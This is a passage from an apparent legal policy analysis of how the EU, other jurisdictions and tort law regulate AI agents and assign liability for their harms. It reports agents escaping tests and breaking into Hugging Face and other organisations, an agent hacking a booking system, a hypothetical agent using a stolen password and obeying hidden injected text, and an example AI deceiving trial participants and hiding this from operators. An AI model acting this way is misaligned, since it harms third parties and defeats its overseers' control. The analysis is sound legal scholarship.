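The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, most systems fall into the categories of limited or no risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and harmful manipulation. The ban on manipulation matters most for agents. For example, a shop's AI sales agent could violate it by pressuring confused elderly customers into subscriptions.

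Between the banned and the free systems are the high-risk ones. They include AI that serves as a safety component of products such as medical devices, and AI meant for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit. A developer may put a high-risk system on the market only after a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses in Annex III, the developer carries out the assessment itself:

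1. It compares its technical documents and its quality management with the Act's requirements.
2. It signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.
3. It registers the system in an EU database.

Article 43 of the Act requires this internal procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, an outside body may have to carry out the assessment.

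Under this procedure, the developer does the assessment itself. Officials may check it later, but the developer doesn't need their approval first. This is still stricter than default permission, because a developer that skips the assessment breaks the law even if its system never harms anyone.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that developers need were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley sets out the resulting timetable:

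- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose AI models
- 2 August 2026: enforcement powers over those models, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI
- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: high-risk uses listed in Annex III
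- 2 August 2028: high-risk AI in regulated products.

In general, a system on the market before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes the design. This exemption will help the maker of a simple screening program more than the developer of an agent, who may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Where a general-purpose agent falls

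The AI Act does not mention agents, but the European Commission's official answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, treats them as covered by the existing definitions. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other EU laws that developers must follow at the same time, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

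The duty to disclose AI applies to agents that interact with people. If the toner agent emails a sales clerk, the clerk should be able to learn that it is software. But the duty protects people, so it probably does not require an agent to identify itself to a website's servers, as Amazon wants Perplexity's agent to do.

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the developer describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold only for buying office supplies has no high-risk purpose, but one sold to help with any office task is harder to classify because those tasks could include sorting job applications.

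The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking applicants. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that human involvement does not change the classification. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

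On this reading, a developer that advertises its agent as able to do anything must follow the full high-risk rules from December 2027. A competitor with identical software avoids them if it carefully excludes high-risk uses, although these exclusions make people safer only if customers obey them.

A customer who ignores them can take on the developer's duties. Suppose the toner firm buys an agent meant for office supplies and uses it to shortlist job applicants. This change of purpose may make the firm the system's "provider", the Act's term for the developer, and require it to assess the system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the 2026 amendments the original developer must then help, for example by disclosing known limitations and failures. But the developer owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so the firm could have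 a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

### Why the fit is poor

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for one. Months later an improved version did much better there, but when the same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessment in the developer's own office would have been a poor guide to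 how it behaved among journalists who were trying to trick it.

The Act's performance measures also suit agents badly. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but accuracy requires a standard for what counts as correct. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing aid, where efficiency, fairness and local policy conflict. Even when the correct result is clear, accuracy doesn't measure how the agent achieved it, so the toner agent would count as accurate if it bought the right cartridge with a dentist's stolen password.

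Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility is spread across several companies. The Act also divides supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for fields such as finance and policing. So the AI Office would supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a small Dutch developer built a toner agent on the same model, Dutch authorities would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model.

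Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to shift oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and connects them to outside systems. Oversight would then cover the stolen password, because this layer determines which accounts an agent can reach.

The criticism applies mainly to the assessment before sale. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to keep managing risks after sale, which suits agents better. But developers of agents outside the high-risk category have no such duty, even though those agents can spend a firm's money and read its files.

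### Agents that escape from tests

The Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models separately. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how. A developer that follows the code must hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable, but the developer decides whether they are. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been able since August to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Europe can therefore act against these models much as California acted against Cruise's taxis after the crash, but Europe issues no permit beforehand.

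The first test of these powers concerns agents that were not yet for sale. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says the central question is whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

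The doubt arises because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Hugging Face's servers are outside the laboratory, but nobody planned a trial on them. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of their main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher Soares interviewed, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

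The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the agent was on sale. Gori's point about the structure of the Act is strong too, and a court would have to decide between them. Enforcement also depends on staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the models has 36 people.

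### Data protection: forbidden unless the law allows it

German lawyers call the opposite of default permission *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt* (prohibition subject to permission), a term from administrative law. For example, a landowner may not build a house until the authority issues a permit, even if the plans meet all the rules. The prohibition exists so that officials can check the plans, and an owner whose plans comply has a right to the permit.

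The Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, finds the same principle in Article 6 of the GDPR, and notes that it already applied under the earlier EU directive. Processing personal data, which includes merely reading or storing it, is unlawful unless it has one of six legal bases:

- the person's consent
- a contract with that person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
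- a public task
- legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh.

The comparison with building permits is imperfect, because a firm does not normally apply to anyone. It decides for itself which legal basis fits and must be able to prove it later. It must consult the data protection authority before starting only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. For this reason some German scholars, including Alexander Roßnagel, reject the term for data protection.

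Still, the GDPR reverses the default for personal data. A private firm needs a legal basis to process it, roughly as a public body needs legal authority to act under Sir John Laws's maxim. If no legal basis applies, the firm may not process the data, even though no law mentions agents.

#### An agent in the inbox

Suppose the office manager gives the toner agent access to the office inbox so that it can check old invoices to see which cartridge the firm usually buys. The inbox also contains a customer's complaint with a home address, three job applications and a message from a colleague who is off sick with depression. The manager's consent to the agent reading the inbox does not cover other people's data.

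Asking every sender for consent is hopeless. A contract is a basis only for data about the person who is party to it, and only as far as the contract requires, so it might cover a customer's order but not a job application. The firm will probably rely on legitimate interests. It must then show three things:

1. It has a legitimate interest. Buying the right toner is one.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. Reading the whole inbox is hard to defend if a search limited to messages from suppliers would find the invoices.
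3. The senders' interests do not outweigh the firm's. People expect a company to filter spam and search its mail, but perhaps not to let another company's software read their messages and act on them.

A firm has a good case if it restricts the agent to suppliers' invoices, but a weak one if it opens the entire inbox. Restricting access is also sensible for security, because the agent cannot leak the job applications to a fraudulent page if it is unable to read them.

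The colleague's message is more difficult. Article 9 requires an additional justification for processing health data, and legitimate interests do not qualify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can make processing the whole set unlawful. Applied literally, this would also make ordinary email search unlawful, so regulators are unlikely to apply it that strictly to a purchasing agent. A cautious firm would still keep its agent away from all personnel matters.

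If the emails reach the developer's servers, the developer also needs a legal basis. It can rely on the firm's if it only follows the firm's instructions under a suitable contract, but it needs its own if it uses the emails to train its next model.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so a private person who lets an agent sort messages from friends needs no legal basis. The AI Act has a similar exemption for private users, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out. Neither exemption covers the company that supplies the agent. An expert opinion published by the German consumer federation vzbv (2019) proposed ending the GDPR's complete exemption for invasive processing and applying selected rules to riskier private activities. The proposal predates AI agents, but an agent that reads years of a family's correspondence is a good example of what it was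 meant to cover.

#### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in. The article therefore covers an AI agent that rejects job applicants or refuses loans on its own, but not one that buys toner.

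Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice read it in 2023 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court also held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A company therefore cannot avoid the article just by having someone else send the refusal.

If the toner firm's agent reads the three applications and rejects two by itself, the firm has probably broken Article 22, a year before the AI Act's rules on hiring software apply. Having a manager approve the agent's list without looking at it would not prevent the breach, because a human must have real influence on the result. So for many agents in Europe, data protection law is currently the stricter constraint, although it was not written with agents in mind.

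### India's fortnight of permission

India briefly demanded that platforms get permission to offer some AI models, but it passed no law requiring this. The IT ministry made the demand in an advisory on 1 March 2024, shortly after an answer from Google's Gemini about the prime minister angered the government. Platforms were told to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Every language model makes mistakes, so the requirement could have covered all of them.

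Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister soon explained that the advisory was aimed at large platforms. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to impose a licensing requirement through an advisory. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and kept a duty to label unreliable output. Government guidelines of November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

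The advisory did not specify a standard that models had to meet or a procedure for testing them. A government that favours licensing still needs a statute, a test and an office to run the system, and India had none of these ready.

### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam and South Korea both have general AI laws that took effect in early 2026, but only Vietnam's requires anything close to permission. Developers in Vietnam classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk systems before putting them into use. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. An outside body must certify those on a list issued by the prime minister before they are used, while developers may assess the others themselves. Medium risk includes systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. A toner agent that only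 clicks through websites would probably be low-risk, but one that negotiates with suppliers by email might require a notification.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to "high-impact" uses much like those in the EU's Annex III, including hiring, loans and healthcare. Companies must tell users about the AI, manage its risks and provide human oversight, but they do not need approval. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry for an official answer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a large developer could treat as a minor cost. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

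### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It covers practical matters that the EU's Act barely touches. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, give each agent an identity that others can trace, and require human approval before steps that are hard to reverse, such as payments. Like the law firm Proskauer, it warns that people may approve an agent's actions without reading them. A toner firm that followed this advice would have prevented most of the accidents described so far. Firms face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but they remain liable under ordinary law for harm they cause.

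The United Kingdom has no general AI law and leaves AI to its existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach to a preference for regulating the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". The financial regulator deals with an agent that manages savings, and the data protection authority with one that reads an inbox. No regulator is responsible for the toner agent as such. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government acknowledged that this approach can produce overlaps and contradictions between sectors. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not delivered it when the paper was written. The paper recommends updating the law for agents.

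Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its version of Article 22, which had prohibited serious decisions about people made solely by software, with some exceptions. Companies may now generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result. The old restriction still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. Companies also still need a legal basis for using personal data.

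### The jurisdictions compared

Whatever they require of AI in general, all of these jurisdictions reserve some medical, legal or financial work for licensed people and firms.

| Jurisdiction | Is prior permission needed? | For what | From whom | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in part | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion; phones, including their preinstalled agents | The internet regulator; the industry ministry | Blocking, removal from app stores or penalties; the phone cannot go on sale |
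| Vietnam | In part | Certificate for listed high-risk systems; notification for other high-risk and medium-risk ones | Outside assessors; the science ministry receives notifications | The developer may not lawfully put the system into use |
| EU: AI Act | Rarely; mostly self-assessment | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the developer itself; an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products | Withdrawal from the market; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
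| EU: data protection | Not from an authority, but a legal basis is required | Any processing of personal data outside private life | The GDPR itself sets the conditions; the firm must prove it meets them | Orders to stop, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | No | Duties of notice and oversight for high-impact uses | Nobody; the science ministry classifies systems on request | No approval to lack; fines of up to 30 million won for breaching other duties |
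| India | No, since 15 March 2024 | Briefly, "unreliable" AI models | Briefly, the central government | Nothing |
| Singapore | No | Voluntary advice on agents | Nobody | Nothing, apart from ordinary liability for harm |
| United Kingdom | Not for AI in general | Regulated fields such as finance and, from 2027 as planned, self-driving cars | The regulator of each field | Depends on the field; up to two years in prison for unauthorised financial business |
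| United States | Not for AI in general | Licensed work such as prescribing; driverless cars in some states | Mostly state boards and agencies | Orders to stop, fines and sometimes prosecution |

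## Liability after harm

In the United States, Britain and Singapore, most agents can go on sale without anyone having to check them first, so a stranger whom an agent harms usually has to sue afterwards. How well this works depends largely on the type of harm. Negligence law, the route that most clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, protects people well against bodily injury but poorly against purely financial loss. The European Union's new product liability rules let victims claim without proving carelessness, but they don't cover purely financial loss.

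The dentist got a bill because the toner agent logged in to a shop with a stolen password, and the firm's customers had their details leaked because the agent obeyed hidden text. Suppose also that a hospital uses the same agent to order drugs, and a patient falls ill because it ordered the wrong strength. None of these people accepted the developer's terms, so its liability disclaimer doesn't bind them as it can bind the toner firm. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that in the last century courts stopped letting makers of physical goods rely on such disclaimers, but that software companies' disclaimers still hold against their users.

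### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- The defendant had a legal duty to take care to avoid this kind of harm.
- The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
- This carelessness caused the harm.
- The victim suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The patient could sue anyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm, such as the hospital if it let the agent order drugs unsupervised, the deployer if it removed a dosage check, or the developer if it tested the model badly.

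Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly for its breadth. Other kinds of liability depend on a particular relationship or activity, such as employment or the sale of goods, but a general-purpose model can injure people in many ways. Negligence also applies when thieves steal a badly guarded model or when a model escapes from a test.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began with such an escape. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still argue that OpenAI had contained them carelessly. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and asked for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). By the end of September, however, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags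 AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

#### No duty to protect strangers' money

The dentist's claim may fail for lack of a duty of care, even if the developer was careless and could have foreseen the login. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's figures, and a lender who relied on them lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for the accountants' negligence. American courts still mostly refuse to compensate "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury to a person or property, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim. They worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims.

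Under this rule, a developer that carelessly releases a dishonest agent generally owes nothing to the people the agent defrauds. The law treats the developer like a stock trader whose escaped parrot chatters about the markets and leads a listener to make a bad investment. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". The customers may face a similar gap, because negligence law seldom compensates distress alone.

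These losses can be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the person harmed has a fair complaint. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a real case in which an Australian asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be serious crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. One argument for the duty is that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Another is that a developer made the agent, and so is closer to its wrongs than an employer is to the wrongs of a dishonest person it hired. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for supervising an employee carelessly, although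 the victims had lost only money. The proposed duty would help the dentist, because the agent's login would have been fraud if a clerk had done it knowingly.

#### The malfunction doctrine

Victims may also struggle to prove carelessness, because the developer holds the records of how it trained and tested the model. Independent experts are scarce too, because many experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to study new models.

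Ramakrishnan therefore suggests a malfunction doctrine, based on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* (the thing speaks for itself). English judges applied that rule in 1863, when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. For agents it would work as follows:

1. The victim proves what the agent did.
2. The court decides whether this was a malfunction. It could ask whether the act would have been a crime or intentional tort if a human had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.
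3. If so, the jury may infer that the developer was careless, without expert evidence. The developer can still present evidence of its precautions.

A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Law professor Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's software.

However, an agent's malfunction does not always show who was at fault. The deployer may have changed the toner agent's instructions, or the firm may have given it a badly worded task. The doctrine also helps only to prove carelessness, which would not be enough if the developer had no duty to protect the dentist's money. The dentist therefore needs both of Ramakrishnan's reforms.

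### Vicarious liability

Employers have to pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, the dentist would only have to show that the agent, while doing its job, did something that would be fraud if a human did it. The firm could be liable because it set the task. Some scholars would hold the developer liable. Either version would close the liability gap for financial losses.

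But as DeMott explains, software is not an agent in the legal sense, so courts would have to extend the rule by analogy. They would also need a standard of care for software. A court could compare the toner agent with a human clerk, with all other agents, or only with agents built on the same model. Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to choose, particularly for tasks that no human performs. This problem hardly affects the dentist's case, since no clerk may use a stolen password. It matters more in the patient's case, because a court would have to decide how often an ordering agent may get a drug wrong and still count as careful.

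Vicarious liability also does not cover some companies that contribute to an accident, such as an outside testing firm that overlooked the agent's tendency to use other people's passwords. It requires an identifiable principal, and Lopez (2026) warns in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner.

### Product liability

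Under American product liability law, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The victim can bring this claim against the developer and any deployer that sold the agent, but not against a firm that only used it. In theory the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but when the complaint is about a product's design, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

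It is also unclear whether software counts as a product under product liability law, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved the question. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeal ruling to guide other courts. Even if software is a product, product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover an agent that escapes from its developer's own tests.

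#### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a 1985 directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

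The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

The last of these resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but it presumes a defect rather than carelessness. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

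Several other rules suit agents well. A developer that still controls its software is liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary security updates. It cannot reduce its liability because an outsider contributed to the harm, so it could not use the author of the hidden text as an excuse. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude liability to victims.

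The patient could therefore claim, but the other two strangers probably could not. The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The dentist lost only money. The customers' data leaked but still exists, so they would have to claim compensation under the GDPR instead. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) pairs the exclusion of lost money with an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

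Developers can also avoid liability in two other ways. They can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may often be arguable when an agent behaves in a new way. Free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt, which may protect some volunteers who build agents. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for it.

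Countries must write the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

#### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Because it would have supported claims under national law, it could have helped businesses and people who had lost only money, in countries that compensate them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

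The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. However, the Act does not give injured third parties a right to compensation.

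### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of strict liability, a neighbour's tiger that bites off someone's hand and dynamite that showers a passer-by with rubble. The victim has to prove that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that its particular danger caused the harm. For AI, the defendant would usually be the developer.

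An agent that buys toner does not qualify for strict liability, because its risks are small and office use of agents is common. The case for strict liability is stronger for the most capable models. After the Hugging Face attack, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that such models pose a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. But law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. A legislature would probably have to impose it.

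#### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for strict liability because developers impose risks on others without paying for them. A negligence rule requires only established precautions and gives developers little reason to invent better ones. Strict liability would give them a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Courts also would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Strict liability partly answers this objection because it depends much less on such norms.

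Strict liability alone cannot deter a disaster so large that the developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Dividing it among the victims gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

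The total would be 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and current law usually also requires malice or recklessness. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury had put the risk at 0.02%, each victim would get $2 million, and nobody has the data to choose between the two estimates. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses before any accident has provided evidence. This is a good reply, but a jury's mistake could bankrupt a company.

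#### A bill for catastrophes

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability only when a model causes at least one of these within a single event or any 12 months:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only their developers would be liable, and contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability would be void. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that others need to run or modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Like California's AB 316, it rules out the defence that the AI acted on its own.

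The bill would help the dentist, the customers or the patient only if their losses were part of a much larger disaster. It also applies when the developer is least likely to be able to pay damages. The punitive damages Weil proposes would make the developer pay earlier, while it still has money.

#### Objections from usefulness and insurance

Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. If they had to pay for every misuse, they might withhold useful abilities, such as finding security flaws for others to repair. Weil would subsidise beneficial uses directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for whatever its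 customers do may prefer to run the service itself.

Geistfeld (2026) raises a less familiar objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Suppose the patient's health insurance pays for the treatment. If the developer is strictly liable, its insurer also has to cover the injury, and the developer raises its prices to pay for that insurance. The public then pays for two policies against the same injury. Strict liability might make agents safer and still leave people worse off, if the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth.

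The objection applies best to injuries like the patient's. Few people have insurance against the dentist's kind of loss or a leak of their data, so there is less coverage to duplicate. The objection also has little bearing on Weil's catastrophes, which are too large for ordinary insurance. Geistfeld's view may still be influential, because the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has put Geistfeld in charge of drafting its work on civil liability for AI.

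### What insurers are doing

Liability law relies on insurers to pay many victims, and insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for harm from AI. Older policies did not mention AI, so they could cover such harm by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked ISO's parent company, Verisk, for tools to deal with the risk.

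The exclusion is optional, as Jones Day (2026) notes, so cover depends on the insurer. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three versions of it and cites a lawyer who has observed more insurers filing with state regulators to use them. The law firm Lathrop GPM finds that some insurers use broader, "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever AI use or development is involved.

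A general liability policy mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so it would probably not have paid the dentist anyway. The exclusions matter more to the patient, who may recover little even after winning in court if a small deployer has lost its cover and cannot pay the damages itself. Jones Day says other policies, such as those for cyber incidents and professional errors, may still cover losses from AI. A cyber policy is the obvious one to check for the leaked customer list.

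Weil would make insurance compulsory and require more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then start paying for risk when they release a model, before any accident. A developer could not release a model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil accepts that this is partly regulation in advance. Because insurers are offering less cover, the requirement could keep many agents off the market, including some harmless ones that insurers do not yet understand.

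### Lawsuits can discourage developers from looking

If a developer's test shows that its agent sometimes uses stolen passwords, the result helps its engineers fix the problem, but it also helps anyone suing the developer over the harm. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This matters more for AI than for most products because few people outside AI companies understand the risks. Developers have this reason to avoid investigation and disclosure under both negligence and strict liability.

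Some evidence suggests that disclosure can be slow. Porcaro cites Reuters reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and revealed further breaches only after more press coverage. These reports fit the warning but do not confirm it, since OpenAI may have needed time to investigate.

A developer close to bankruptcy might also take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since another large claim could hardly make its position worse. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such auditors could be personally liable.

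Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and calls for regulation before harm occurs. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law instead, because detailed regulation might be premature. Ramakrishnan attributes this change of view to the emergence of highly dangerous capabilities.

### Safe harbours and no-fault funds

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it takes specified precautions. Matthew Scherer proposed one in 2016. Developers would ordinarily be strictly liable for harm caused by AI systems that a government agency had not certified as safe, while people harmed by certified systems would have to prove negligence. Developers might be less reluctant to investigate risks, because they would have to show the agency their test results to gain protection. But the agency would know little about what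 users would later ask a general-purpose agent to do, and a protected developer would have less reason to exceed the agency's standard.

Europe has little room for such a scheme in claims over defective products. Under the European Union directive, national laws cannot limit a company's liability to victims. Obeying safety rules protects a developer only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

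A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries through a public scheme and barred most lawsuits over them. The United States has a smaller fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. In 2019 Jin Yoshikawa proposed universal no-fault insurance for personal injuries in response to AI. Such a fund could pay a victim without a long trial, even if nobody could identify the agent's owner. The European Union's Product Liability Directive lets member countries set up funds for victims of defective products when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable.

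A compensation fund can weaken developers' incentive to prevent accidents. If every developer pays the same levy, a careful developer saves nothing on it, so contributions should rise with the harm each developer's agents cause. This is practical for frequent, small accidents but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

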